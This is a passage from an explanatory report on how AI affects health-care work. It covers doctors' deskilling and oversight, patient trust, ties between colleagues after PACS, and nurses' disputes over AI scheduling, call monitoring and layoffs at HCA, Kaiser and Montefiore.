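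Some doctors think that losing certain skills would be acceptable. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the American health system MetroHealth, recalls worrying that young surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, they don't need to because the technology has improved.

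van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the Polish study, make a similar case. They call the change "skill reallocation": doctors who spend less effort spotting growths can spend more on examining the whole bowel and deciding what to do. In a reply published with the letter, the Polish researchers described their own study as meant to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

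Chehade's comparison has a weakness. A keyhole surgeon doesn't need to know open surgery to tell whether her instruments are working, but a doctor may need the old diagnostic skill to recognise when the AI is wrong. Doctors also need that skill when the computers fail, for example after a cyberattack.

### How patients see doctors who use AI

Even if AI improves a doctor's decisions, patients may not trust the doctor more. In an online experiment that Reis and colleagues published in 2025, American adults saw advertisements for fictional family doctors. They rated the doctors as less competent, less trustworthy and less empathetic if the advertisement said they used AI, even if only for administrative work.

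People who judge a doctor by one line in an advertisement may be less forgiving of AI than patients who have been looked after by the same doctor for years. The result still matters for dehumanisation, because it suggests that patients may take the use of AI as a sign that the doctor cares less. It also gives doctors a reason not to mention AI, but they could lose more trust if patients find out later.

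### Whether a hurried person can oversee AI

Human oversight is the usual remedy for all these problems. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk AI, including most medical devices that use AI, although an amendment in July 2026 postponed those duties until August 2028. The Health Foundation's survey showed that the public finds oversight reassuring.

Oversight rules may give less protection than that reassurance implies. Sánchez points out that a clinician can satisfy such a rule by signing a recommendation without examining it. If a doctor approves 50 AI suggestions a day and 98% of them are right, she will meet one mistake a day on average, and it will look much like the other 49 suggestions. Thinking about each suggestion for a minute would take 50 minutes, using up time that hospitals hope AI will free for patients or for extra appointments.

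Sánchez suggests that AI helps most where its output is quick to check, as when a radiologist looks at a marked spot. But checking a chatbot's diagnosis of a complicated illness takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis, so a hurried doctor will probably either trust the answer or ignore it without checking.

Ignoring AI advice can also be a mistake. In a 2024 trial, 50 doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4, which is now far out of date. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it 74%, and the model alone 92%. The researchers thought some doctors might have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, though they didn't test this. A human check can therefore make a decision worse, which is a problem for anyone who defends oversight purely as a way to reduce errors.

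The law can push doctors towards accepting or rejecting AI advice, since they may be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a right one. The body that handles negligence claims against the NHS in England has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part, according to an opinion article by Daniel Sokol that Sánchez cites. Sokol advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected AI advice, and to give a reason other than that the AI gave it. This would make it harder to sign off on the advice without thinking, but it would also add paperwork.

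Even the most careful nurse could not have discovered from her own patients that the sepsis model missed two-thirds of cases. Hospitals have to look for failures like this by testing a model on their own patients before they use it and measuring its results afterwards. Counting how often staff overrule a tool is less informative, because a low figure could mean either that the tool is excellent or that nobody is checking it.

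Oversight of AI works best when the clinician checking it has time, can form her own view and isn't punished for disagreeing. Without these conditions, the hospital can still blame her for a bad decision, even though no one has thought it through on the patient's behalf.

### Keeping skills in use

By 2026, hospital leaders were treating deskilling as a practical problem. At a conference reported by Tanner, Eric Poon of Duke Health said that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable", and asked which skills clinicians need to retain. *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026) reported that Banner Health, another American health system, scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees. In October, *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reported that hospitals were adding safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgement.

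Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI, and to schedule regular practice with the AI switched off. Sánchez suggests that clinicians write down their own list of possible diagnoses before they look at the AI's. In the sepsis case, the nurse could record how the patient looks before she opens the alert. Recording a judgement first takes little time and preserves an independent opinion, but nobody has shown that it leads to better diagnoses.

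Practising without AI raises an ethical problem if the AI finds more disease. A patient examined on a day when the AI is switched off may receive worse care so that her doctor can maintain their skills, and she might reasonably object. Simulated cases, which van de Sande and colleagues include as an option, avoid this problem. They would be particularly useful for trainees, who could learn to make a diagnosis unaided before they learn to check one made by AI.

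## How AI affects ties between colleagues

Hospital staff who can ask a program for advice have less reason to ask each other. Software has weakened ties between colleagues before. When hospitals replaced film with digital images, radiologists lost much of their everyday contact with other doctors. There is much less evidence that AI has the same effect, and some staff say AI helps them work together.

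### What else happens when someone asks a colleague

Suppose a first-year doctor on a night shift isn't sure what dose of antibiotic to give a patient with pneumonia and weak kidneys. She asks a senior doctor she meets in the corridor. He tells her the dose, explains why the kidneys matter, asks how the patient is breathing, and says to ring him if the next blood test is worse. Now a second doctor knows about the patient, and she knows whom to call later that night. He may also notice that she is upset because another patient died earlier in the shift.

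If a junior doctor asked a program about a dose rather than asking a senior doctor, she could get the same answer and perhaps a clearer explanation, but the senior doctor wouldn't hear about the patient or find out how she was coping. *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards* (Schulte, Kander and colleagues, 2026) quotes a similar argument about workplaces in general: when a chatbot supplies information that a person used to supply, workers lose chances to form the connections that make them feel they belong.

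These connections matter at handover, when one shift passes its patients to the next. A nurse is more likely to say "I can't explain it, but I'm worried about him" to a colleague she knows. They also matter after a death. *Leadership behaviour in preventing and reducing workplace loneliness and social isolation*, a review of research in health care, reports that support from peers and leaders can ease loneliness at work, for example when a leader arranges for staff to meet a chaplain.

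But some of the questions doctors ask a program would never have gone to a colleague. The first-year doctor might have looked up the dose in a book, or guessed because she was afraid of seeming stupid. If she would have guessed, the program gives her help she wouldn't otherwise have had. A senior doctor who gets fewer routine questions may also have more patience for the difficult ones.

### When doctors stopped visiting the reading room

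When scans were on film, a doctor who wanted to see one usually went to the radiologists' reading room and often discussed the patient with them there. Around 2000, hospitals adopted picture archiving and communication systems (PACS), which show scans on computers throughout the building.

In *Impact of filmless radiology on frequency of clinician consultations with radiologists*, Reiner, Siegel and colleagues (1999) measured the effect of filmless radiology at a veterans' hospital in Baltimore. The rate of in-person consultations with radiologists fell by 82% for general radiography (ordinary X-rays) and by 44% for cross-sectional imaging, such as CT scans, even though the hospital was doing more scans than before. The main reason was that doctors could easily see the images elsewhere.

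The smaller fall for cross-sectional scans suggests that doctors still wanted help with the harder images. If AI follows the same pattern, it will first replace the easy questions doctors ask colleagues. This could do harm, because new doctors may get to know their colleagues by asking easy questions, and they will later need those colleagues' help with hard ones.

Digital imaging brought substantial gains. In *Impact of filmless imaging on the frequency of clinician review* (1998), an earlier study of the same hospital, 98% of the clinicians surveyed said images were easier to get, and doctors looked at more of them in nearly every part of the hospital. *Clinicians' perspective of picture archiving and communication systems* reports that clinicians in Johannesburg could start planning treatment before the patient had returned from the radiology department. For a seriously injured patient,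 that earlier start is probably more valuable than a conversation between two doctors.

The drawbacks appeared more gradually. Ridley's *Fostering radiologist-clinician relationships in the age of PACS* describes a study in which the anthropologist Allison Tillack interviewed ten radiologists and five other specialists. All ten radiologists believed they had much less contact with other doctors than before and were less likely to know relevant facts about the patients whose scans they read. The other specialists often looked at the images without reading the radiologist's report, and rarely sought a radiologist's opinion unless they already had a good relationship with that person. Doctors who had built such relationships when scans were on film could still rely on them, but younger colleagues had fewer chances to build any.

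Researchers in Sweden reached a more positive conclusion. Aspelin, Lindsköld and colleagues (2007) found that radiologists, once isolated authorities with sole access to the images, became specialist consultants in a network and were more involved in patients' care. *The impact of PACS on radiologists' work practice*, which draws on 46 interviews between 1999 and 2005, describes a similar change. This conclusion and the less positive one could both be right, since a radiologist can have a larger formal role in a team and still get fewer visitors.

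Tillack later observed four reading rooms in an American hospital for ten days each. Two were among the clinics whose doctors used them, and two were in the basement. The figures below come from Ridley's *Key to clinician interaction?*, except the last two rows, which are calculated from the rest.

| | Rooms among the clinics | Basement rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Scans read | 930 | 443 |
| Visits | 46 | 5 |
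| Phone calls | 47 | 40 |
| Messages sent through software | 7 | 30 |
| Visits per 100 scans | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| All contacts per 100 scans | 10.8 | 16.9 |

The basement radiologists were in touch with other doctors more often per scan, but they hardly ever saw them in person. A hospital that counted only contacts would have missed how rarely they met. The rooms also handled different kinds of scan, and Tillack warned that the culture of each department might explain the results better than its location.

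One radiologist whose room was next to the orthopaedic surgeons told Tillack that he struggled to get through his work because people kept dropping in. He still thought the arrangement was a big improvement and liked his job more because of it.

Parikh and Lexa (2026), in *Radiologist burnout*, say that radiologists have become more isolated from patients and other doctors since picture archiving and communication systems (PACS) came into use, and that social isolation is associated with burnout. But in *Breast Remote Reading*, a survey of breast radiologists, those who could read mammograms at home reported similar levels of job satisfaction and burnout to other respondents.

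Parikh and Lexa say AI's long-term effect on social support among radiologists is unknown. It could keep them at their screens for longer, or free time for them to spend with colleagues. PACS gave other doctors access to images, but they still needed someone to interpret them. AI could go further because it can interpret the images for them.

### Loneliness among people who work with AI

The best-known research on AI and loneliness at work predates most current AI tools. In *No person is an island* (2023), Tang and colleagues ran four studies with 794 employees in Taiwan, Indonesia, the United States and Malaysia. People who interacted more with AI at work felt lonelier, and this loneliness was linked to insomnia and more drinking after work. They also felt a stronger need for company, which seemed to make them help their colleagues more.

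The first of the four studies covered 166 biomedical workers, according to the Institute for Public Relations, but the research wasn't about hospital wards. One study was a field experiment, which can give evidence of cause, but HealthDay's *Working With AI Might Make for Lonely Workers* (2023) reports that the researchers said their findings didn't prove that AI causes loneliness.

In *Effects of Employee–Artificial Intelligence (AI) Collaboration on Counterproductive Work Behaviors (CWBs)*, Meng, Wu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 167 people to read one of four descriptions of a job. The employee worked either a lot with a helpful AI or hardly at all with an unhelpful one, and the boss was either emotionally supportive or not. Participants then rated how lonely they felt from 1 to 7.

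| | Hardly any work with AI | A lot of work with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive boss | 1.39 | 2.05 |
| Unsupportive boss | 3.75 | 3.71 |

Participants were randomly assigned, so the descriptions probably caused the differences, but they only imagined the job, and some may not have been employees. On average, AI raised loneliness only among those who imagined a supportive boss, which contradicts Meng and colleagues' conclusion that a supportive boss weakens AI's effect. Perhaps those who imagined a cold boss already felt so alone that AI made no difference. The boss made a far larger difference to loneliness than AI did, at about two points.

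*Associations of artificial intelligence use at work with psychological distress* (Bather, Cuevas and colleagues, 2026) analysed a much larger survey of real workers. The survey covered 6,238 employed American adults in March 2026, of whom 839 had health care jobs. Among those who used AI at work, 28.0% felt lonely at least sometimes, compared with 24.8% of those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance.

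Bather and colleagues found a clearer link between AI use and loneliness after adjusting for income, education and region. AI users tend to earn more, and high earners are less lonely, which had partly hidden the association. In the final analysis, an increase of one standard deviation in the number of tasks people did with AI was associated with a 13% higher rate of loneliness, but also with slightly higher satisfaction with life. Everyone answered only once, so the link may reflect lonely people turning to AI more. The question was also about loneliness in general, and someone can be lonely at home but have good friends on the ward.

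Schulte and colleagues' review, published in November 2026, sorted 216 sources on AI as a hazard to workers into 14 categories chosen in advance. Only 22 sources supported loss of human connection at work as a hazard, and six of those were original research. By comparison, 120 were about unemployment and related harms. These counts show how much people have written about each hazard, not how serious it is. The review excluded work that dealt only with AI's benefits, and most of its sources either didn't specify the workers or were about office staff.

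### Rudeness and reputation in hospitals

*The dark side of Gen-AI-assisted clinical work collaboration* (You, You and Owino, 2026) surveyed 468 doctors and nurses at one hospital in Xiamen, China, in three rounds. Staff whose work involved more generative AI felt more alienated from their work, which seemed less meaningful and less their own. They also admitted to more incivility between doctors and nurses, such as curt or dismissive replies. The paper suggests that checking AI's output and worrying about who is responsible for it use up patience that staff would otherwise have for each other.

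The link between alienation and rudeness was stronger among staff who rated their own emotional intelligence highly, although the researchers had expected emotional intelligence to protect people. Spacing out the questionnaires makes it easier to see what came first, but it doesn't rule out other causes. For example, being short of time might lead a nurse both to use AI more and to snap at doctors.

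AI could also affect how much clinicians respect each other. In a 2025 experiment by Yang and colleagues, clinicians rated a fictional doctor as less skilled if the doctor relied mainly on generative AI to make decisions. The penalty was smaller if the doctor used it only to check a decision. This gives clinicians a reason to keep quiet about using AI, as patients' reactions do. A junior doctor may worry that asking either a senior or an AI program for help will make her look weak, but she can ask the program in private. The colleague who takes over her patient might then never learn that the plan came from AI.

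### Nurses who say AI helps the team

Some nurses think AI helps staff work together. In *Nurses’ Experiences With Artificial Intelligence* (Alanazi, Tawfik and colleagues, 2026), 14 intensive care nurses in Egypt described the tools they used, and 11 supported the idea that these tools help communication and teamwork. One said that with AI "everybody will see the clear and accurate information". Nurses also thought structured reports made handovers clearer.

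This is plausible, because a tired nurse can easily forget to mention an allergy. But the researchers asked about communication and didn't observe any handovers. Some of the tools nurses mentioned, such as barcode scanners for medicines, weren't necessarily AI, and any shared electronic record would also let everyone see the same information. A report complete enough to replace the conversation could make handover more accurate but remove one of the few moments when two shifts meet.

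Clinicians in other studies rarely mention harm to ties with colleagues. Henzler, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Healthcare professionals’ perspectives on artificial intelligence in patient care*, reviewed 72 studies of 15,325 professionals. Three studies suggested AI could improve teamwork and coordination, while all the obstacles the review listed under relationships concerned patients. This may mean that few clinicians worry about ties with colleagues, or that few researchers ask about them. Henzler and colleagues counted a survey answer only if at least 70% of respondents agreed with it, so a worry shared by half of them wouldn't have counted. The AI was also hypothetical in 62 of the 72 studies.

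*When Healthcare Professionals Use AI* (Huo, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a Chinese survey of 280 health professionals, carried out in February and March 2024. Those who used AI more had greater well-being at work, partly because they felt more "relatedness", the sense of being close to others and valued by them. This may not mean that AI strengthens ties between colleagues, because a sample question for relatedness asked whether the AI itself seemed to care for and support them "like a colleague". A doctor who agreed might get on well with her team, or might be using the AI to make up for poor relationships with them.

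### A trial that would count conversations

None of these studies of AI measured whether hospital staff talked to each other less after they started using it. A stepped-wedge trial, like the Wisconsin trial of AI scribes, could measure this. One ward at a time, in random order, would get an AI assistant for clinical questions, and phone and message logs would show how often staff contacted each other. The logs wouldn't be enough, as the basement reading rooms show, so observers would also need to sit on the wards, including at night, and record who spoke to whom and roughly what about.

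The researchers could ask everyone which colleagues they would go to with a worry, and repeat the question a year later. They could also ask senior and junior doctors which patients they were most concerned about, and compare the answers. If the two groups' answers grew more different on wards with the assistant, information would no longer be reaching the people who needed it. Questions about loneliness should be about work, and nurses and care assistants should take part as well as doctors. To see whether any of this affected patients, the researchers could measure how long patients whose condition had worsened waited to see a senior doctor.

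It would matter little if staff asked each other fewer questions about doses, as long as they still talked about frightening cases and deaths. If those conversations declined too, the hospital could set aside time for them or have the assistant prompt juniors to call a senior. A hospital that can't run a trial could at least count conversations before and after it introduces an assistant, as the Baltimore hospital did with visits to radiologists. The count would have to start before staff changed their habits.

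## How AI scheduling, monitoring and job cuts change nursing work

Hospitals also use AI to manage the people who work in them. Software chooses nurses' shifts, times their phone calls and takes over some of their colleagues' jobs. Nurses who say that this dehumanises them usually mean that it treats them as units of labour. Many are speaking from experience with tools they already work with. But most of the accounts come from union members in disputes with their employers, and the employers reject much of what the nurses say.

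### The AI Now study

*AI Comes for Nursing* covers more of these tools than any of the news reports. Wells and Park listed the AI tools that nurses identified in focus groups, added others from industry and news sources, and refined the list after feedback from a workshop. They left out older scoring systems that add up points by fixed rules, since those don't learn patterns from data. They then looked closely at three products: the scheduling tool Timpani, the bedroom camera Oxevision, and Epic's charting software.

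This method can't show how common the tools or their faults are. Wells and Park also write as critics. They call AI a "marketing term" rather than a coherent set of technologies, and they deny that the United States has a shortage of nurses. The AI Now Institute has accused AI firms of building "an opaque health infrastructure".

Their main argument doesn't depend on that stance. They say it isn't enough to ask whether a tool works technically, because it can also change who has power over whom and how people care for one another. For example, a scheduling program could fill every shift and still leave nurses feeling interchangeable.

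### How software sets a shift

HCA Healthcare, the largest American hospital chain, developed the AI scheduling tool Timpani with the data-analysis company Palantir. HCA has introduced it at roughly 130 of its 190 locations since 2023, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026), which summarises an investigation by the magazine Wired.

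According to Healthcare Brew, hospital scheduling systems generally analyse patients' appointments, open beds and surgical units, the hours staff have already worked and how well their skills match patients' needs. With Timpani, nurses also enter their preferences, including "red days" when they don't want to work, and the software then generates a schedule.

Nurses in the AI Now study said Timpani had made them work six shifts in a row, according to El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026). They also described ignored leave requests and one badly understaffed intensive care schedule, according to *研究：部分工会护士反映医院AI工具可能在“帮倒忙”* (2026), from the Chinese news service Gelonghui. *HCA nurses raise questions over AI-enabled scheduling tool* (Twenter, 2026) reported similar complaints from several HCA locations.

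Amber Retzloff, a critical care nurse in Florida and a union leader, told Wired that she had requested 50 particular shifts over four months. More than half the time, she said, the software gave her different ones. HCA's account of Timpani differs from the nurses' on most points:

| | Nurses' account | HCA's account |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A team at headquarters in Nashville reviews appeals without speaking to the nurse | Nursing leaders make the final decisions |
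| Requested days off | Within a year, Timpani had put essentially every nurse at one Missouri facility on a red day | Timpani schedules nurses on 1% of their red days, on average |
| Experience | Some shifts have too few experienced nurses | Over 98% of schedules include a mix of skills and experience |
| Staff leaving | Several nurses quit because of Timpani | Retention has improved |

Some of these claims conflict less than they seem to. Suppose nurses mark two red days a week, or about 100 a year. If the software overrode 1% of them at random, each nurse would lose one a year on average, and about 63% would lose at least one. That is fewer than "essentially every nurse", but it shows how a low override rate can affect most of a hospital's nurses. Lee Barker, the Missouri nurse who made the "essentially every nurse" claim, had to delay a long-planned doctor's appointment.

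HCA's figure on experience is also consistent with the nurses' complaint. Retzloff, who has worked at the bedside for ten years, recalled recent shifts when all four of her colleagues were junior, and those shifts would arguably still count as having a mix of experience.

Both sides could be partly right about who decides if the nursing leaders with the final say work in Nashville. Nurses told Wired that some local managers could edit the schedules at first but now have to flag problem shifts to the central team. A ward manager may know that one nurse's father is dying and that another wants a Saturday off for a party, but a distant team that never speaks to either nurse sees only that both have asked for time off.

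Human schedulers can be unfair too, for example by giving their friends the best weekends. HCA Healthcare says that its scheduling software, Timpani, has drastically reduced the hours managers spend on schedules and the use of expensive contract nurses. In its magazine, the company quotes Kalli Lynch, who coordinates a neonatal intensive care team and finds it easier to enter preferences and pick up extra shifts by app. Her team is fairly small, though, and scheduling gets harder as teams grow, according to the magazine.

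### Scores that help decide how many nurses a ward needs

Hospitals have to estimate how many nurses their patients need before they can schedule staff, and some use automated acuity scoring to do this. *Digital Defense Toolkit* defines this as using an algorithm to score the severity of each patient's condition, which helps the hospital estimate how much care the patient will require.

The score includes only work that has a category. Deb Quinto Capistrano, a nurse at Kaiser Permanente in San Francisco, told the magazine of National Nurses United, a large American nurses' union, that she teaches patients about their condition throughout their stay. Epic's acuity system gives her points for this only when a patient is about to be discharged. A hospital that relies on such a score may therefore schedule too few staff for this part of relational care.

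Michael Kennedy, a neurological intensive care nurse, wrote in *I’m a neurology ICU nurse*, with Isobel Cockerell, that his hospital's system produced a "seemingly random score that nobody understood", on a scale from one to infinity. Nurses could no longer point to a number to show that a patient was sick enough to need a nurse's full attention.

Hospitals have some reason to use a common score rather than rely on nurses' own estimates, since tired nurses might overstate their patients' needs and take staff from wards where nurses complain less. But that doesn't justify preventing nurses from correcting the score. In a National Nurses United survey described by Advisory Board (2024), 40% of nurses whose workplaces used software to predict patients' outcomes, complications and discharge needs said they couldn't change the scores to reflect their own judgement.

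### Timed calls and rated empathy

Kaiser Permanente, a health care provider with more than 12 million American patients, employs nurses to advise them by phone. In The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026), seven current and former nurses said that Kaiser records how long each call lasts and uses software to predict each day whether nurses are being unproductive or answering too slowly. AI systems have also rated the nurses' empathy and tone of voice. The nurses said that call time counts towards a monthly performance score, and that managers routinely criticise nurses or call them to a meeting if they spend more than 15 minutes with a patient.

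One nurse wanted to comfort an elderly woman who had just learned that she had terminal cancer and who was also caring for her daughter, but held back for fear of a reprimand. Another nurse, Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, stayed on the line for more than an hour with a suicidal man until the police reached him, although she expected the call to spoil her average call time for weeks. Sanchez, a union representative, hasn't seen Kaiser fire anyone over call times.

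A Kaiser spokesperson denied that it judges staff by their average call time or enforces "call time metrics", and said that people review the output of any tools it uses to check quality. Kaiser wouldn't share details of its systems, citing security, so outsiders can't easily settle the dispute. The nurses spoke out as their union was starting contract talks in which AI was likely to be an issue. This gave them a motive to complain publicly, but it doesn't make their accounts false.

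A long call probably affects a nurse's average less than she fears. If she takes 25 calls a day that usually last 12 minutes, a single hour-long call adds less than half a minute to her weekly average. She would feel much more pressure if managers criticised individual calls. Sanchez says she has accompanied colleagues to meetings where managers found nothing wrong with a call except its length.

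Hospitals can time calls without AI. In 2002, critics attacked Kaiser for paying call-centre workers, though not nurses, bonuses for keeping calls short. AI also lets employers judge how staff sound at low cost. A nurse under both kinds of pressure might learn to sound warm while keeping calls short, which would improve the software's rating more than it would comfort a frightened caller.

Diaz (2026), in *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched*, reported a survey in which 65% of hospital nursing professionals described behavioural tracking. Tracking can range from a badge that shows where a nurse is, which she might welcome if a patient attacked her in an empty corridor, to software that scores her voice. The 65% figure is therefore weak evidence of how many nurses work under monitoring like that described at Kaiser.

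Hospitals and nurses also disagree about what the technology is for. *Why some nurses see AI as workplace ‘surveillance’*, in Becker's Hospital Review, covers an event where a speaker for Michigan nurses said algorithms use data about staff to make "unreasonable and inaccurate decisions about patient care and staffing". The state's hospital association replied that hospitals use AI mainly to improve patients' outcomes.

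Research on other workplaces supports the nurses' claim that monitoring is stressful. Scientific American describes a meta-analysis in which any type of monitoring, subtle or obvious, tended to increase stress. In a 2024 study of more than 3,500 Canadian workers, those who thought their employer was watching them reported more pressure and less autonomy. But stressed workers may be quicker to notice surveillance, so the Canadian study doesn't establish whether the stress or the sense of being watched came first.

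### Drafts that nurses have to correct

Charting tools give nurses more control than scheduling or monitoring does, because the software writes a draft from the patient's record or the nurse's speech, and nurses can change what it writes. Pennic (2026), in *Ambience Healthcare Unveils AI-Native Inpatient Nursing Suite to Reduce Cognitive Burden*, reports the launch of one product that summarises a patient's chart and another that turns speech into entries in flowsheets, the grids where nurses record observations. UCLA Health has worked on a tool that summarises recent events in a chart and another that drafts a report for the next shift.

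But nurses have to find the mistakes before they can correct them. In EMARKETER's *Nurses' AI use surges, but training and time-savings lag as skepticism remains*, 83% of nurses who used AI said its answers were rarely or only sometimes accurate enough to use without double-checking. Half said it had saved them little or no time the last time they used it. AI scribes have saved doctors a little time, but the nurses in this survey also used AI for other tasks, such as patient education and looking up drugs, so the results aren't directly comparable.

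A nurse who misses an error may also get the blame. Wells and Park found that hospitals often give nurses no guidance about who is responsible for a tool's mistakes. The 118 nurse managers surveyed for Black Book Research's *Nurses Week Report* (2026) were open to AI charting if it reduced duplicate work, left nurses in control and didn't shift legal risk onto them.

Incredible Health, a company that helps hospitals hire nurses, reports in its *2026 State of Nursing Report* that 44% of nurses now use AI at work, up from 15% a year earlier, and that 86% of users are satisfied with it. Among regular users, 37% worry less than they did a year ago about AI taking their job, compared with 12% of nurses who only watch colleagues use it. Nearly half of those who only watch worry more.

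As with doctors, nurses who like AI are more likely to use it. Satisfied users also use it mostly for administrative work, where a nurse can usually ignore a bad draft and write her own note, but she can't ignore her shifts in the same way. Nurses can therefore be highly satisfied with AI in general and still strongly dislike Timpani.

### The layoffs at Montefiore

On 12 July 2026, Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx laid off 12 nurses, some of whom had worked there for decades. They were utilisation review nurses, who examine patients' records and show insurers that the care was medically necessary. Their union, the New York State Nurses Association, says Montefiore replaced them with AI-powered software from Datavant, according to TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026).

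The dispute was especially bitter because nurses at several New York hospitals had gone on strike for 41 days from 10 January and won a three-year contract with safeguards against AI. Marilyn Shuler, one of the 12, said she and her colleagues returned from the strike to find their workflows had changed without explanation. About three months after the union contacted management, all 12 received 45 days' notice. Shaiju Kalathil, a Montefiore nurse on the union's executive committee, said the layoffs violated the contract.

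Montefiore described the software as a nonclinical program that helps with paperwork. Joe Solmonese, a senior vice-president, called the union's claims "inaccurate and misleading" and said the hospital invests in technology to get patients the best care. He didn't address the contract in the statement TechSpot quoted.

How much patients lose depends on what the 12 nurses did. If they mostly filled in forms, software could do the work without making care less personal. Shuler says the role often involved complex discussions of medication changes and discharge plans. If Shuler is right, the hospital also lost experienced people who could explain to an insurer why a frail patient wasn't ready to go home.

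### The heart monitors in Ohio

Mercy Health's Springfield hospital plans to phase out dozens of telemetry technicians, according to *Community Outraged When Hospital Moves to Automate Healthcare Jobs With AI* (Wilkins, 2026), published on 27 November. These technicians watch patients' heart rhythms on monitors and alert bedside staff in an emergency. The hospital says it is "upgrading patient monitoring technology" to bring critical information closer to the bedside. Wilkins uses the term "AI", but the quoted hospital statement does not. A representative of the technicians' union, SEIU District 1199, said it was meeting administrators to "determine next steps" for the people affected.

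The hospital's argument is partly reasonable, because a nurse who gets an alert directly doesn't have to wait for a technician to call her. But a technician can also decide not to call after seeing that a patient set off the alarm by brushing his teeth. If the new system filters out fewer false alarms than technicians do, it will interrupt nurses more often, perhaps while they are comforting someone. A local resident who had spoken to several nurses at the hospital expected the change to give them more work.

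Utilisation review nurses and telemetry technicians do most of their work away from the bedside. If their jobs are cut, the main danger to relational care is that their remaining tasks will fall to bedside nurses. Neither hospital's case yet shows whether this happens, and in Ohio the change had barely begun.

### How strain on nurses could reach patients

A nurse with too many patients or inexperienced colleagues has to leave something undone. Relational care is likely to suffer first, because a conversation can usually be put off while medicines have to be given on time. More urgent care can be delayed too. Retzloff said that on her shifts with four junior colleagues, she had to postpone care for the sickest patients while she guided the junior nurses through milder cases.

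Strain could also affect patients by making nurses short-tempered. In the Chinese hospital study of rudeness, it was more common among staff who felt alienated from their work. Strain could also lead nurses to resign, leaving patients with nurses who know the ward less well. At Kaiser, nurses described an immediate effect on care, in which a dying woman got less comfort than her nurse wanted to give.

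Studies that predate these tools have repeatedly linked low nurse staffing to more deaths, and research on monitoring links it to stress. Researchers have not measured whether the software itself leaves wards short of staff or makes nurses care for patients less well. HCA rejects the claim that Timpani "is designed to reduce staffing at the expense of patient care". Barker says workplace injuries rose in the tool's first year at the Missouri facility, but injuries to staff don't measure what happened to patients, and other changes could have caused the rise.

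HCA is unusually well placed to find out because it has introduced Timpani gradually and still has about 60 locations without it. It could compare patients' falls, infections and complaints at each hospital before and after the change, and also compare them with those at hospitals still waiting for Timpani. The benefits Bot Mutiny reports from a paper by an HCA executive concern managers' time, contract nurses, retention and the mix of staff.

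Outsiders would have more trouble. National Nurses United says that HCA has refused its requests for information about the technology. In July 2026 Angelique Russell, a former data science manager at HCA, sued the company, alleging that it had fired her for raising concerns. She says it routinely deleted the data that Timpani uses to build schedules, making it impossible to audit how well the tool worked. HCA hadn't formally responded in court when Wired published its article. If she is right, some evidence about the tool's early years may no longer exist.

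### What nurses have won and what they want

American nurses have gained some protection through contracts. Becker's Hospital Review reports that nurses at 17 HCA hospitals recently secured safeguards on AI. Some union contracts also require hospitals to tell nurses when they introduce it, but the Michigan speaker complained that hospitals "don't always follow the rules and tell us". Notice alone also gives nurses little power, since a hospital can announce a tool and still install it.

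The Montefiore dispute shows that stronger clauses also need enforcing. At the Missouri facility, the union of about 500 nurses has filed a grievance saying that HCA doesn't do enough to honour their scheduling preferences, and the case will probably go to arbitration. An arbitrator may have to decide how often HCA can let a program override a nurse's requests before it breaks an agreement written for human managers.

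A new California law, SB 947, forbids companies to dismiss or punish anyone based on AI alone. A person has to review the decision, and the employer must notify the worker in writing. The law might help a nurse punished because of a computed score. It would do less for a nurse who is given an unwanted Sunday shift, or whose manager merely asks why a call took so long. In July, the state's lawmakers were also considering a bill to protect doctors and nurses from retaliation if they override automated recommendations about care.

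Many nurses want a say before their hospital buys AI tools. In a survey by the publisher Elsevier, covered in Axios' *Nurse AI adoption lags behind doctors* (2026), 41% of nurses said organisational decisions don't reflect their views enough. *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust* reports a 2026 survey by the website Nurse.org in which only 19% believed nurses had meaningful input into choosing and introducing AI tools, while 40% said they had none and 41% weren't sure.

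Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI, partly because a new tool can add work to a shift (Hagland, 2026, *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*). Nurses who will use a tool can ask practical questions that an executive might miss, such as whether they will need to enter the same blood pressure twice.

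Many American unions want workers involved in introducing AI but don't reject the technology, according to Tech Policy Press. National Nurses United takes a harder line. Cathy Kennedy, one of its presidents, traces its early opposition to its long fight against older algorithmic tools promoted as a solution to nursing shortages. Michelle Mahon, its assistant director of nursing practice, argues in the union's *Risky Business* that most companies offer no proof that their products are safe or effective. Nurses have also campaigned against Palantir having any presence in hospitals, Alvarez (2026) reported in *'Purge Palantir!'*.

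In early 2024, National Nurses United surveyed more than 2,300 registered nurses, and 60% disagreed with a statement that they trusted their employer to put patients' safety first when introducing AI. That share is striking because people tend to agree with survey statements. But the union campaigns against AI and was surveying its own members, so nurses elsewhere may trust their employers more.

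Nurses who distrust their employers don't necessarily oppose AI. In a 2026 survey for McKinsey's *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI*, the vast majority of American nurses believed that AI could help improve patient care. The share who named lack of knowledge among their top three concerns fell from 36% in 2024 to 22%, and McKinsey concluded that trust was now the main barrier. Letting nurses correct a score or speak to whoever sets their shifts may therefore do more to win them over than extra training.

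Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reports that nurses in California and New York City have also protested that hospitals are investing in AI while wards remain dangerously short-staffed. A legal minimum number of nurses per patient, which California already has, limits how thinly any program or manager can staff a ward. It wouldn't have solved Retzloff's problem, though, because it would count four junior nurses the same as four experienced ones. A rule for her ward would also have to set a minimum number of experienced nurses.
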